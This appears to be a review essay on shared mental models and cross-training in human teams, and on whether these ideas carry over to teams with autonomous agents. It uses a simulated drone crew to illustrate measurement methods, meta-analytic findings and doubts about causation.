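# Shared mental models and cross-training in human teams, and whether they transfer to teams with autonomous agents

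## What are shared mental models and cross-training?

A shared mental model is similar or compatible knowledge that team members hold about their task and their team. Cross-training is training each member in the other members' duties. Since about 1990, team researchers have argued that people who learn one another's jobs should come to understand the work in similar ways and therefore coordinate better, especially when they are too busy to talk. Researchers developed these ideas on human aircrews, ships' crews and laboratory teams. Robots and software agents now fill some roles in such teams, and it is an open question whether the same ideas apply there.

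A simulated drone task shows the problem that the theory addresses. *How Packaging of Information in Conversation Is Impacted by Communication Medium* (Bibyk, Blaha and Myers, 2021) describes a task in which a pilot, a photographer and a navigator fly an unmanned aircraft and photograph as many ground targets as they can in 40 minutes. Each has two screens, which show some information that everyone can see and some that only that role can see. A target may have a permitted range of speeds and of altitudes, and it has an effective radius, the distance within which a photograph counts. The pilot has to get these numbers from the other two. A navigator might send "s 200-500 a 1000-2000 r 5", which a pilot who knows the shorthand reads as 200 to 500 knots, 1,000 to 2,000 feet and five nautical miles.

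The navigator has to send the correct numbers early enough for the pilot to act on them. The photographer cannot take a good picture while speed or altitude is still changing, so the aircraft has to settle before it enters the radius. Suppose the navigator has mastered navigation but has never thought about the pilot's job. The navigator sends the correct numbers as the aircraft nears the target, the pilot starts to climb at once, and the aircraft enters the radius still climbing. Nobody misread a screen or passed on a wrong figure, but the team loses the photograph and the points because the navigator didn't know that the pilot needs time.

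### What members know, and what "shared" means

*Teamwork in multi-person systems*, by Paris, Salas and Cannon-Bowers, uses the now-standard definition of a team: two or more people who work interdependently and adaptively toward a goal they value, each with a specific role, for a limited time. Interdependence means that members need something from each other to do their own part well. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) therefore does not count several people as a team if they report separately to an officer and receive separate orders.

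A mental model is a person's organised knowledge of how something works, used to explain and predict it. Lim and Klein (2006, *Team mental models and team performance*) take this definition from Rouse and Morris (1986) and stress that a mental model reflects the person's perception of reality, so it can be wrong. The pilot has a mental model of the aircraft. The navigator in the example had a good model of the route but a poor one of the pilot's job.

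Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse (1993), in *Shared mental models in expert team decision making*, proposed that a team is most likely to be effective when its members share four models. The equipment model covers the tools and technology. At the drone station, it would include the fact that the camera is useless during a climb. The task model covers procedures, strategies and conditions, such as the rule that a bad photograph costs points. The team interaction model covers responsibilities and patterns of communication, such as the navigator sending the limits and the pilot acting on them. The team model covers the teammates' knowledge, skills, attitudes, strengths and weaknesses. For example, a navigator who knows that today's pilot is a beginner might send the limits earlier than usual.

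Later researchers mostly combine the four models into two. Taskwork knowledge, which covers equipment and task, is knowledge of what has to be done. Teamwork knowledge, which covers interaction and teammates, is knowledge of who does what with whom. In *The Five-Factor Perceived Shared Mental Model Scale*, van Rensburg, Santos and colleagues (2022) doubt that this merger holds up, because knowing how members should communicate is different from knowing where in the team a particular expertise lies. They also add a fifth kind of content, time, which is a shared understanding of when the work has to happen. The navigator's mistake was about timing, which none of the original four models covers explicitly.

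Knowledge also differs in form. In *The Role of Shared Mental Models in Developing Team Situational Awareness*, Stout, Cannon-Bowers and Salas borrow a division of knowledge into declarative (facts and relationships), procedural (steps and their order) and strategic (what to do when the plan fails or information is missing). They consider strategic knowledge the most important in fast-changing conditions, because facts and sequences are static until somebody applies them. All three people at the drone station may know that altitude limits exist and when to send them, but still disagree about what the pilot should do if the target is close and no altitude has arrived.

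Team members can "share" a mental model in different senses. In the strictest sense, they have identical knowledge. In a weaker sense, their knowledge partly overlaps. Stout and colleagues prefer a third definition, in which members' knowledge may differ as long as it is compatible, meaning that each member can correctly interpret and predict what the others do. They give the example of a pilot and a flight officer in a fighter aircraft. The pilot probably does not need to understand in detail how the radar operates, since that is the flight officer's job. But the pilot does need to know when the radar scope lacks crucial flight information, in order to supply it.

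Full overlap would also defeat the purpose of having specialists. Organisations divide work because one person cannot learn or do all of it, and a navigator who spends hours mastering the camera has less time for navigation. Stout and colleagues suggest that specialists need to know what information a teammate needs from them and when in the sequence to provide it. They present this as speculation and concede that, without experiments, it is hard to say which knowledge a team must share. However, the first studies to measure shared mental models and relate them to other features of a team scored how similar the members' knowledge was, which is not quite the same as how compatible it was.

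Team members' mental models can also be similar without being accurate. Similarity is how closely members' models agree with one another, while accuracy is how closely they match an expert's model or the facts. If all the members of a drone crew wrongly believe that the pilot should start climbing on entering the radius, their models are very similar, but the crew will miss every target that requires a climb, and no member will question the timing. Lim and Klein describe the general danger in similar terms, as a team that has little conflict and works in an orderly way toward the wrong priorities.

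### Where the idea came from

Psychologists first used mental models to explain how individuals understand machines and other systems. Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse extended the idea to teams in 1990. Until then, team research had focused on what observers could easily see, especially communication, and had done little to explain how good teams adapt and coordinate without lengthy discussion.

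Studies of aircrews had already linked shared knowledge to crew effectiveness. In 1952 Hemphill and Rush gave members of B-29 bomber crews a multiple-choice exam on the duties of seven crewmates. Crews whose members scored higher were also rated more effective. Cream reported a similar pattern in 1974. In 1990 Orasanu re-analysed transcripts of ten two-person crews flying the same scenario. The effective crews talked roughly as often as the ineffective ones, but their captains planned more, and Orasanu concluded that the plans helped to build a shared mental model of the situation.

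Stout and colleagues, who review this work, count the exam studies as indirect support and Orasanu's conclusion as an explanation after the fact. That seems right. A crew with more experience or more capable members would probably do well both on the exam and in the air, even if one had no effect on the other. Nobody measured the mental models of Orasanu's crews.

The US Navy turned the idea into a research programme. In 1987 a missile attack nearly sank the USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, and in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a hostile aircraft and shot it down during a battle with Iranian boats. Green (1994), in *The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance*, traces the Tactical Decision-Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme to these incidents, which drew attention to how people make decisions under pressure.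 Earlier Navy programmes had tried to give commanders more time by processing and displaying information faster. TADMUS added decision theory and training for individuals and teams.

The programme also needed tasks that researchers could run in a laboratory. *A Performance Assessment Task for Examining Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Dwyer, Hall and colleagues, 1992) describes one, a simulated radar display called TANDEMS. The user has to work out whether each blip is an aircraft, a ship or a submarine, and whether it is friendly or hostile. The clues, such as speed, altitude and signal strength, are in three separate menus, and the experimenter can make some of them contradict others. Much of the research on cross-training uses students and simulations of about this complexity, so the conditions are quite different from those on a warship.

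Green's thesis also shows how loosely people used the term "shared mental model". In its experiment, the tactical action officer periodically briefed the team on the situation, and Green describes this briefing as providing the shared mental model. A briefing gives people a common picture of the current situation. Stout and colleagues distinguish that picture from the mental model, which is the lasting knowledge that members bring to the situation and use to interpret it.

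### Three depths of cross-training

Cross-training varies in depth. In positional clarification, the shallowest form, an instructor tells members about another role. For example, the navigator learns that the pilot needs the limits early because the aircraft has to settle before it reaches the radius. In positional modelling, members watch someone perform the role. The navigator sits behind the pilot during a practice mission and sees that when the limits arrive late, the pilot has to climb in a hurry and the team loses the photograph. In positional rotation, members perform the role themselves. The navigator flies toward a target and has to wait for limits that a teammate has not sent.

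The methods differ a good deal in the time they take. A briefing takes minutes, but rotation requires teaching people enough of another job to make the practice worthwhile. At the drone station, training for one role alone takes three modules, each followed by a test. Researchers have therefore wanted to know how deep the training has to go. Sabella compared clarification and modelling in *The impact of cross-training on team processes and performance*, while Cannon-Bowers, Salas and colleagues (1998) studied rotation in three-person teams at a simulated radar task in *The impact of cross-training and workload on team functioning*.

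### The proposed chain from training to performance

The theory connects training to performance through four causal links.

1. Cross-training raises interpositional knowledge, which is what a member knows about the jobs of the other members. (Some papers call it interrole knowledge.)
2. Interpositional knowledge makes the members' mental models more similar.
3. Similar models allow implicit coordination, in which members meet a teammate's needs by anticipating them, before the teammate asks.
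4. Implicit coordination protects performance under high workload, where workload is the demand a task places on a person or a team relative to what they can handle in the time available.

Link 4 rests on the idea that talking takes attention away from other work. Explicit coordination, as Green describes it, relies on requests and responses. A pilot who has to ask for the altitude at every target must attend to asking, and interrupts a navigator who is planning the next leg. Neither will notice this on a quiet mission, but when targets come quickly, the questions take attention that both need for other tasks. A navigator who sends the altitude unprompted avoids the problem. The theory therefore predicts that shared mental models matter more under heavy load than under light load, which experimenters can test.

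Stout and colleagues treat interpositional knowledge as consistent with the team interaction model, one of the four models that members are supposed to share. If it is part of that model, link 2 is nearly true by definition, and no experiment could count against it. To make the link testable, we have to distinguish what one person knows from how similar two people's knowledge is. A navigator, for example, can learn a great deal about flying while the pilot learns nothing about navigation. It is also unclear why knowing a colleague's duties would make people's models of the equipment more similar, so any effect should appear mainly in teamwork knowledge. In *The impact of cross-training on team effectiveness*, Marks, Sabella and colleagues tested roughly this narrower version of the chain, from cross-training through shared team-interaction models to coordination and performance.

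Cross-training can also work without most of the chain, simply because people who have learned a second job can do it. The UCSD Department of Psychiatry's *Cross Training*, a short guide to the method, lists among its benefits that members can cover tasks from other roles. Green reports the hypothesis that superior teams rearrange themselves in this way when one member has too much to do. A photographer who takes over part of an overloaded navigator's work helps the team even if nobody anticipates anyone else's needs. A better score after cross-training is therefore weak evidence for the theory unless the experimenters also measured the steps in between.

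### Autonomous agents and mixed teams

An autonomous agent is a robot or program that fills a role in the team and chooses its own actions within that role. A mixed team has at least one person and at least one autonomous agent that depend on each other's work. The National Academies do not count a soldier's helmet or map as a teammate, because a team member must be capable of interdependence and of some autonomy in carrying out its part. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, compare an autopilot with an autonomous drone that flies as a pilot's wingman. The pilot sets the autopilot's heading and altitude, but has to give up control to the drone and trust it to respond usefully to unforeseen threats. Lyons and colleagues admit that the distinction is partly subjective, since both machines run on algorithms.

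Some researchers prefer not to call people and machines a team. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that the word "teammate" raises false expectations, and that terms such as "supertool" make it clearer that the machine serves human goals and that people stay in control. The National Academies committee saw some merit in this but kept the word. It held that calling a person and a machine a team does not imply that they have equal abilities, responsibility or authority. Search-and-rescue dogs, for example, work in disaster teams, and nobody expects them to search as a human would. The definition therefore depends on what a member does in the team and leaves open whether a machine can have a mental model.

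In one of the experiments that Bibyk and colleagues analysed, a program that simulates human cognition was the pilot in ten of the drone station's teams, with people as navigator and photographer. Like any pilot, it depended on the other two for speed, altitude and radius. Unlike a human pilot, it had trouble working out what a message referred to when the details were spread over several texts, so the experimenters told participants to put everything about a waypoint into a single message.

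## How can a shared mental model be measured?

Nobody can observe a mental model directly, so researchers ask team members to complete a task that draws on their knowledge, such as rating or ordering a set of ideas, and then compare the results. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010), in *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models*, divide measurement into three decisions: how to draw out what each member knows, how to represent the way that knowledge is organised, and how to combine the members' results into one team score. Researchers have made these decisions in many ways.

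### Turning ratings into a network

One of the most common methods starts with a list of concepts, which researchers normally draw up from a detailed analysis of the task. For the drone station, the list might include the altitude limit, the climb and the photograph. Each team member independently rates how closely related every pair of concepts is, for example from 1 (unrelated) to 7 (highly related). With n concepts there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so eleven concepts require 55 ratings per person, and twenty would require 190.

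Many of those ratings reflect indirect connections. Pathfinder, an algorithm that turns the ratings into a network, removes the weaker of these connections. It first converts ratings into distances, so that closely related concepts are near each other. With the settings team researchers usually choose, it then removes the direct link between two concepts if there is a detour through other concepts whose steps are all shorter than that link. For example, a pilot might rate "altitude limit" and "climb" 7, "climb" and "steady flight" 6, and "altitude limit" and "steady flight" 3. Subtracting each rating from 8 gives distances of 1, 2 and 5. Both steps of the detour through "climb" are shorter than 5, so Pathfinder removes the direct link between "altitude limit" and "steady flight".

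### Agreement and accuracy

To compare two networks, researchers can divide the number of links found in both by the number of different links found in either. The invented example below uses six concepts from the drone task, which allow 15 links. The expert knows the aircraft has to finish climbing and fly steadily before it reaches the effective radius. The navigator and the photographer both think the climb starts at the radius.

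| Link | Navigator | Photographer | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude limit – climb | yes | yes | yes |
| Effective radius – photograph | yes | yes | yes |
| Altitude limit – speed limit | yes | yes | |
| Climb – effective radius | yes | yes | |
| Steady flight – photograph | yes | | |
| Speed limit – effective radius | yes | | |
| Altitude limit – steady flight | | yes | |
| Climb – steady flight | | | yes |
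| Steady flight – effective radius | | | yes |
| Speed limit – steady flight | | | yes |

The navigator has six links, the photographer has five, and they share four, so their similarity is 4/(6 + 5 − 4) = 0.57. They agree fairly well about how the task works. Accuracy uses the same formula with the expert's network in place of the teammate's. Both teammates' networks are inaccurate, as each shares only two of the expert's five links. The navigator scores 2/(6 + 5 − 2) = 0.22 and the photographer scores 2/(5 + 5 − 2) = 0.25. Six links placed at random would also match two of the expert's on average, so the navigator's score is no better than guessing.

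Pathfinder's own index, C, applies the same ratio to the links around each concept and averages the results, so it can give a somewhat different number. For a team of three, researchers can average the scores of the three pairs.

This kind of scoring treats all links as equally important. The navigator's link between steady flight and the photograph is sensible, but it lowers the navigator's accuracy as much as the mistaken link between the climb and the radius. The links also have no direction, so two people who disagree about whether the aircraft should climb before the radius or inside it may both rate the two concepts as highly related and produce the same link. Accuracy depends on the choice of expert, which matters when there is more than one good way to fly a mission. Ratings also miss knowledge that people can't express as ratings. An experienced pilot may know by feel when an aircraft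 is about to settle, but the grid would not show it.

### Correlations, sequences and causal maps

Researchers can also correlate one member's ratings directly with another's, without building a network. Some papers call the result a QAP correlation, after the quadratic assignment procedure. *Evaluating shared mental model measures*, a comparison of several methods, points out that its value equals the ordinary Pearson correlation. The procedure affects only the test of statistical significance, which has to account for the dependence among ratings in the same grid. Lim and Klein calculated both QAP correlations and Pathfinder similarity for their teams, and the two were very close.

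The same ratings can count as complete agreement or as substantial disagreement, depending on the formula used to compare them. A correlation ignores differences in overall level. If one member rates three pairs 7, 5 and 3 and another rates them 5, 3 and 1, the correlation is a perfect 1, although the second member thinks all three pairs are less related. The distance ratio instead adds up the differences between the two sets of ratings and divides by the largest total possible, so 0 means identical ratings and 1 means the greatest possible disagreement. On a 1-to-7 scale, these ratings give 6 out of 18, or 0.33.

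Team researchers often use concept maps in which people put events in order. In *Evaluating shared mental model measures*, 96 pairs of students flew together in a combat flight simulator. Each student arranged eight actions, such as "find the enemy" and "protect your teammate", in the order they thought a mission required, and a pair's score was the number of links that appeared in both sequences. This method could catch the navigator's mistake about timing. It works poorly for actions that continue throughout the mission, such as watching for enemy planes, because they have no single place in a sequence.

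Causal maps require more detail: whether one concept influences another, whether it increases or reduces it, and how strongly. They are also more tedious to fill in. The experimenters gave the students the causal map last because they thought the students would be more likely to persevere with it after the simpler measures, but acknowledged that tiredness might have affected the answers.

In all these methods, the researcher supplies the concepts. In cognitive mapping, members instead describe the task in their own words, and researchers code the concepts and relationships. This avoids forcing an expert's categories on members, but it makes comparison harder, because the models of two members who use different words for the same idea can seem less similar than they are.

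### Scoring knowledge of other people's jobs

A single expert network is a crude standard for a team of specialists. In *Measuring Team Knowledge* (2003), Cooke and colleagues developed measures for which they scored each member's answers against a separate key for each role, and they used these measures in a study of cross-training with 36 teams. They measured taskwork knowledge with relatedness ratings, and teamwork knowledge with questions about the information that members have to pass to one another.

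Positional accuracy is how well a member's answers match the key for their own role, and interpositional accuracy is how well they match the keys for the other roles. Suppose a navigator's network scores 0.60 against the navigator's key, 0.20 against the pilot's and 0.30 against the photographer's. The navigator's positional accuracy is 0.60, and their interpositional accuracy is 0.25, the average of the other two scores. If cross-training raised that average to 0.45, the navigator would have learned something about the other jobs, whether or not the team's models had become more similar. Researchers can therefore test the first two links in the proposed chain separately.

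Knowledge tests with an answer key can hide differences between team members. If two people each answer six of ten questions correctly, they get the same score but may share as few as two correct answers. To find out how similar their knowledge is, the researcher has to compare their answers question by question. A test of separate facts also reveals little about how a person connects them.

No score described so far directly measures compatibility, the sense of "shared" that Stout and colleagues prefer. Similarity scores count even harmless differences between specialists as disagreement. Role-specific keys help because the navigator gets credit for specialist knowledge. Someone still has to decide which parts of the pilot's job a navigator needs to understand, because a key covering the whole job does not identify them.

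### Asking members whether they agree

A much quicker approach is to ask members how similar they think their understanding is. The five-factor scale by van Rensburg and colleagues has 20 items, which all begin "Team members have a similar understanding about" and end with phrases such as "our deadlines" or "how to communicate with each other". Members rate each item from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). There are four items on each of five topics: equipment, execution (how to do the tasks), interaction, composition (who has which skills) and time. The questions take a few minutes and suit almost any team, whereas a rating grid needs a new task analysis for each kind of work.

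The researchers tested the items on three online samples of 287, 275 and 288 people who worked in teams, and on 340 members of 100 teams in organisations. In the first sample, the items about execution and time did not separate into two factors, so they rewrote the items about time. In the third sample, a five-factor model fitted the answers much better than a one-factor model (a comparative fit index of 0.97 against 0.81, where 1 is the best possible). As expected, total scores correlated positively with an older four-item scale (0.66) and negatively with reported conflict in the team (−0.37).

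The five factors still overlap heavily. Van Rensburg and colleagues cite a test in which a factor is distinct if the square root of the average variance it explains in its own items is greater than its correlation with any other factor. Execution fails this test against all four other factors, because its square root is 0.72 and its correlations with them range from 0.74 to 0.84. Burtscher and Oostlander (2019), in *Perceived Mutual Understanding (PMU)*, developed a different scale of the same general kind and found a single dimension in three samples totaling 566 people. Their items were different, so this does not refute the five factors, but the five-factor scale's total score looks safer to use than its five separate scores.

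A team's average is meaningful only if members of the same team answer more alike than members of different teams. In the 100 teams, about 27% of the variation in total scores lay between teams, and the reliability of the team averages was 0.62, which is fair to good by the guideline the researchers used. For composition, the reliability was only 0.32, which is poor and suggests that members of the same team had rather different impressions of how well they understood one another's abilities.

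A larger gap is that all this evidence comes from what people reported about their teams. The researchers did not compare the scores with a measure of what members actually knew, and they acknowledge that members may think they agree when their models have diverged. Marhefka, Mohammed and colleagues (2018), in *We Are Not in Sync, But We Think We Are*, measured both perceived and actual similarity in how members understood the timing of their work. Teams took longer to complete tasks when the two did not match. This could happen at the drone station if the pilot and the navigator were both sure that they agreed about when to climb, because neither would have a reason to raise the subject.

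### Measuring while the team works

Mental models change as a team gains experience, and a single measurement cannot show this change. Mohammed, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *Time for temporal team mental models*, used two methods to measure members' understanding of timing at two points in 98 three-person teams working on a simulated emergency. Repeated measurement can show that members' models have become more similar, but it is hard to do often because the team must interrupt its task to rate, for example, 55 pairs of concepts.

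In *Are you with me?*, Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2026) instead look for discrepancies in the team's conversation. Each of their 20 pairs had a spotter with written descriptions of the targets and a photographer who could see further but depended on the spotter to know what to look for. A language model used the transcripts to track what each person appeared to believe. It flagged contradictions between the two, false beliefs, beliefs with no support either way, and omissions, where one person's mental model lacked something the other knew. It found 1,447 discrepancies, and omissions were the most common. This gives much more detail than a single similarity score, which cannot distinguish a contradiction from missing information.

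However, the method can use only what people say aloud. A team that coordinates implicitly would leave little evidence in a transcript, and the software might record an omission when both members knew a fact and saw no need to mention it.

### Do different methods give the same answer?

The most direct way to test whether different methods give the same results is to use them on the same teams. In *Mental Model Metrics and Team Adaptability* (2010), Resick, Murase and colleagues had 56 four-person student teams run a simulated city that suffers an earthquake. Members rated how related the key decisions were to each other, ranked the same decisions by priority, and rated the importance of each one separately. The researchers turned the relatedness ratings into Pathfinder networks. The three methods gave largely different results about which teams had similar or good models, and only the networks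 were related to how well teams adapted and performed.

Earlier comparisons reviewed in *Evaluating shared mental model measures* also found little agreement between measures. Banks and Millward (2007) found no significant correlation between paired ratings and a measure of shared procedural knowledge. Dorsey and colleagues (1999) found positive correlations between paired ratings and concept maps scored for accuracy, but the correlations were too low to suggest that both methods measured the same thing.

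DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus pooled results from 23 studies and found that the measurement method also affects how strongly the similarity of members' mental models correlates with team process (behaviour such as planning, coordinating and backing each other up). After correction for measurement error, the correlation was 0.31 with Pathfinder networks, 0.17 with concept maps and card sorting, and −0.05 with questionnaires and rating scales. They conclude that a measure must capture how knowledge is organised if it is to predict process. For team performance, every method gave a positive correlation.

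That conclusion is plausible but rests on few studies. The Pathfinder figure comes from three studies with 116 teams, and the paper gives its confidence interval as 0.31 to 0.31, which is unrealistically narrow. By the standard formula, the uncorrected correlation of 0.28 in 116 teams has a 95% interval from roughly 0.10 to 0.44, so Pathfinder may be no better than concept mapping. Results also varied widely across the five questionnaire studies. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus warn against fine comparisons between methods.

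Studies that disagree about shared mental models may have measured different things. A report that training "improved shared mental models" could mean that members' networks of concepts became more alike, that members scored higher on a test of one another's duties, or that they felt more confident that they agreed. A team can improve on any one of these measures without improving on the others.

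## Do teams with similar mental models perform better?

Teams with similar mental models do perform better on average, but the relationship is modest. In pooled studies, similarity correlates with team performance at about 0.3 after correction for measurement error, and the accuracy of the models correlates with it about as strongly. It is much less certain that either one causes better performance, because most researchers measured teams' existing models and did not try to change them.

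### Flight pairs, infantry teams and tank crews

Mathieu, Heffner and colleagues (2000) ran an early laboratory test in *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance*. Fifty-six pairs of undergraduates flew missions in a PC-based combat flight simulation, and each student separately rated how concepts about the task and the team were related. Pairs with more similar models of either taskwork or teamwork went on to show better team process and performance. Team process fully accounted for the link between similarity and performance, which fits the theory that similar models improve performance by improving coordination.

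The effect was probably small, though. In their analysis of measurement methods, DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus list a single study of 56 teams that used network software, which appears from its size and method to be this one. They report correlations of 0.17 with process and 0.14 with performance. With 56 teams, a correlation of 0.14 has a 95% interval from about −0.13 to 0.39, so the true correlation could easily be zero.

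Lim and Klein tested the idea outside the laboratory with 71 infantry teams in the Singapore Armed Forces, each with seven or eight soldiers starting their compulsory service. The army had assigned the soldiers to teams at random and gave every team the same training programme. Ten weeks after the teams formed, the members rated 91 pairs of statements about taskwork and 91 about teamwork. Three weeks later, each team spent a day on a jungle circuit, where it laid an ambush, secured a road junction, evacuated casualties and carried out other standard tasks while assessors rated its efficiency and the quality of its work. The assessors' ratings correlated 0.29 with the similarity of taskwork models and 0.21 with the similarity of teamwork models.

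None of these teams had very similar models. Similarity averaged 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, and about two-thirds of teams would have fallen between 0.16 and 0.24. The three army captains who supplied the expert models averaged 0.71 with each other on taskwork and 0.59 on teamwork. The study therefore compares teams whose members' models had little in common with teams whose models had slightly more in common, and it can't show how teams would perform if their members agreed as closely as the captains did.

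Similar taskwork knowledge is sometimes linked to team performance when similar teamwork knowledge is not. Mathieu and colleagues studied 422 air traffic controllers in 43 Navy tower teams and found that similar taskwork models were linked to effectiveness, but similar teamwork models on their own were not. Lim and Klein report the same difference in a 2005 laboratory study by Mathieu and others. The difference matters for cross-training, which should mainly improve teamwork knowledge. However, the pooled results for performance are close (0.31 for taskwork and 0.27 for teamwork), so these two studies are not enough reason to dismiss teamwork knowledge.

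The theory also predicts that shared knowledge helps most when a team can't rely on routine. Marks, Zaccaro and Mathieu tested this in *Performance implications of leader briefings and team-interaction training for team adaptation* (2000), with 237 undergraduates in 79 three-person tank platoons. They varied whether the teams received leader briefings and training in how to interact, and whether the simulated environment was routine or novel. Both the briefings and the training affected the members' mental models. As expected, the models predicted performance more strongly in the novel environment.

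### Averages across studies

The most widely cited estimates come from DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (2010), who pooled 65 studies with 3,738 teams. After correction for measurement error, team cognition correlated 0.43 with team process and 0.38 with performance. "Team cognition" is a broader category than shared mental models, however. It includes transactive memory, in which members know different things and also know who knows what. For mental models alone, the corrected correlations are lower:

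| | Team process | Performance, all measures | Performance, objective measures | Performance, subjective ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Accuracy | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.43 |

A correlation of 0.30 is useful but leaves much of the variation in team performance unexplained. If similarity and performance scores both follow a normal distribution, about 60% of teams with above-average similarity would also perform above average, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

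The correlations are higher when a person rates the team's performance than when researchers use an objective measure, such as a simulation score. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus offer two explanations. Raters may give a team better marks because it seems to understand its work, or the objective scores may depend more on things the team can't control.

DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus found that shared models were less strongly correlated with performance in action teams, such as combat crews, than in decision-making or project teams. The theory predicts the opposite, because action teams have to synchronise their movements and have little time to talk. The correlation, which here combines similarity and accuracy, was 0.25 in action teams, 0.40 in decision-making teams and 0.52 in project teams, although the last figure comes from only three studies with 100 teams. It was also lower in highly interdependent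 teams (0.28) than in moderately interdependent ones (0.38). The correlation with process was higher in action teams (0.33) than in decision-making teams (0.15), as the theory predicts. These comparisons are between studies that differ in many other ways, so they don't refute the theory, but they don't support the common claim that performance depends most on shared models where people have least time to talk.

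The estimate also depends on how similarity is measured. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus separately analyzed 23 studies of similarity and found an overall correlation with performance of 0.33. The correlation was 0.23 for relatedness ratings, 0.31 for concept maps and card sorting, and 0.39 for questionnaires and rating scales. It was 0.56 for maps that researchers drew from members' own descriptions, but that figure came from only 47 teams. Questionnaire results correlated with performance even though they had shown no relationship with process.

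Questionnaire measures of shared understanding may correlate strongly with performance partly because the same person often rates both. Johnsen, Espevik and colleagues (2022), in *Coordinating Mechanisms Are More Important Than Team Processes*, studied 80 Norwegian emergency teams, each with a dispatcher and two ambulance workers, on real missions. Right after a mission, the dispatcher rated how far the team had reached a shared understanding and their own satisfaction with the team's performance. The two ratings correlated at 0.60. The researchers also counted acts of teamwork in the mission recordings, and this count correlated at only 0.04 with the rating of shared understanding.

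A dispatcher who is pleased with a mission will probably rate everything about it highly, which would explain the 0.60. The count of teamwork acts is also an imperfect standard, because recordings capture little implicit coordination. Still, the ratings seem to measure how people feel about their team more than what they know. Van Rensburg and colleagues cite earlier work with a similar pattern, in which actual similarity was associated with performance, whereas perceived similarity was associated with team viability, roughly a team's capacity to keep working together.

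*The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork* (Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues, 2017) updated the 2010 analysis with newer studies, bringing the total to 128. The overall correlations, 0.38 with process and 0.35 with performance, barely changed. A later analysis by the same group, *Conditioning team cognition* (2021), also found a correlation of 0.35 with performance, ranging from 0.22 to 0.42 depending on the kind of team.

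In 2010, transactive memory had a stronger relationship with performance (0.44) than mental models did (0.32, for similarity and accuracy together), which suggested that it was better for team members to know different things than the same things. The 2017 update reversed the order, with 0.29 for transactive memory and 0.39 for mental models. If the older figures carried over unchanged, the added studies must have averaged roughly 0.17 for transactive memory and 0.37 for mental models before correction. The 2017 paper's sample sizes are also inconsistent, with 4,943 teams in total but 7,775 in the performance estimate. I would not put much weight on either ranking.

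### Similarity or accuracy?

Researchers disagree about whether the accuracy or the similarity of team members' mental models matters more. Edwards and colleagues (2006), in *Relationships among team ability composition, team mental models, and team performance*, followed 83 pairs through a two-week training programme on a complex task and found that accuracy predicted performance better than similarity did. Lim and Klein review three other studies, which conflict on whether accuracy is related to performance. Marks, Zaccaro and Mathieu found that teams with accurate models performed better, but Webber and colleagues (2000) found no significant relationship. Mathieu and others (2005), who allowed for the possibility that experts have different but equally good models, found no significant relationship between performance and the quality of the models alone.

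We can't say with confidence whether accuracy or similarity is more important. In Lim and Klein's data, taskwork accuracy had a higher simple correlation with performance than taskwork similarity did (0.42, against 0.29). But the teams came from three battalions with different commanders, trainers and assessors. When the researchers controlled for battalion and entered both scores together, similarity had the larger standardised coefficient (0.32, against 0.19 for accuracy). In the 2010 meta-analysis, accuracy was slightly more strongly correlated with performance, but the 90% confidence intervals overlap heavily (0.26 to 0.42 for accuracy and 0.22 to 0.38 for similarity).

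Part of the difficulty is that the two scores tend to rise together. In the Singapore teams, they correlated 0.57 for taskwork and 0.53 for teamwork. Some of this correlation is arithmetic, because two people who both closely match the expert must also match each other. But two people can match each other without matching the expert, as in the example of the navigator's and photographer's networks.

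### Does either one cause better performance?

The theory explains the correlation between similar models and good performance by saying that similar models make coordination easier, but good coordination could also make models more similar. A navigator and a pilot who talk clearly and review each mission will learn how the other thinks, and they would probably have flown well together even without that knowledge. Kozlowski and Ilgen, whom DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus quote, think the influence runs both ways: "Process begets structure, which in turn guides process."

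A third factor could also produce both similar models and better performance. *Team Composition, Cognition, and Effectiveness* (2010) describes 67 three-person teams that performed a simulated search and capture task. Teams with higher average cognitive ability had more similar and more accurate models. People of higher ability would presumably also search better, whether or not they agreed with each other. Edwards and colleagues found that the accuracy of models, but not their similarity, accounted for part of the link between ability and performance. This suggests that ability may improve performance partly by making models more accurate.

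Lim and Klein's design deals with some of these problems. Random assignment makes large differences in ability between teams less likely, and the researchers measured the models three weeks before the assessment, so performance in the assessment can't have affected them. But the teams had spent ten weeks together by then. A team that worked well during those weeks could have developed similar models as a result, and still have been working well at the assessment in week thirteen. To rule this out, researchers would need to know how well the teams performed before their models began to converge.

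Marks, Zaccaro and Mathieu come closer to a causal test because they chose which teams received the briefings and the training. This supports the claim that these interventions changed the models, but it doesn't settle whether the models then changed performance, because the researchers could not assign mental models directly. A leader's briefing might, for example, give the team a better plan, which might improve both its results and its members' agreement. Later experiments on cross-training face the same difficulty.

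For the same reason, the meta-analysis does not settle the question of causation, although mental models had almost the same correlation with performance in experiments (0.31) as in other studies (0.32). Researchers may manipulate something other than the models in an experiment, and the correlation between models and performance is then as ambiguous as it would be in the field. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus acknowledge that they did not address causation.

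There is also a gap in the evidence for the theory's most distinctive claim, that teams with similar mental models can coordinate implicitly and so need to communicate less. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus note that the vast majority of studies looked at explicit processes. Those studies show that teams with similar models plan and communicate better, but they don't show that these teams need less communication.

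### Interactive team cognition

Some researchers think it is a mistake to look for a team's cognition in its members' matching knowledge. In *Interactive Team Cognition*, Cooke, Gorman and colleagues (2013) argue that team cognition is an activity. A team thinks by exchanging information and adjusting to events, they argue, and what its members know is only one part of that. Cooke's group worked for years with three-person drone crews like the one described earlier, and the drone task illustrates their view well.

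Suppose the navigator, the pilot and the photographer all know that the pilot needs the altitude limits early. The navigator is busy with a change of route and sends them late, and neither of the others asks for them. The crew misses the photograph, even though its members would get full marks on any test of that knowledge. They failed to communicate during the mission, and a rating grid that each person fills in alone beforehand cannot detect that.

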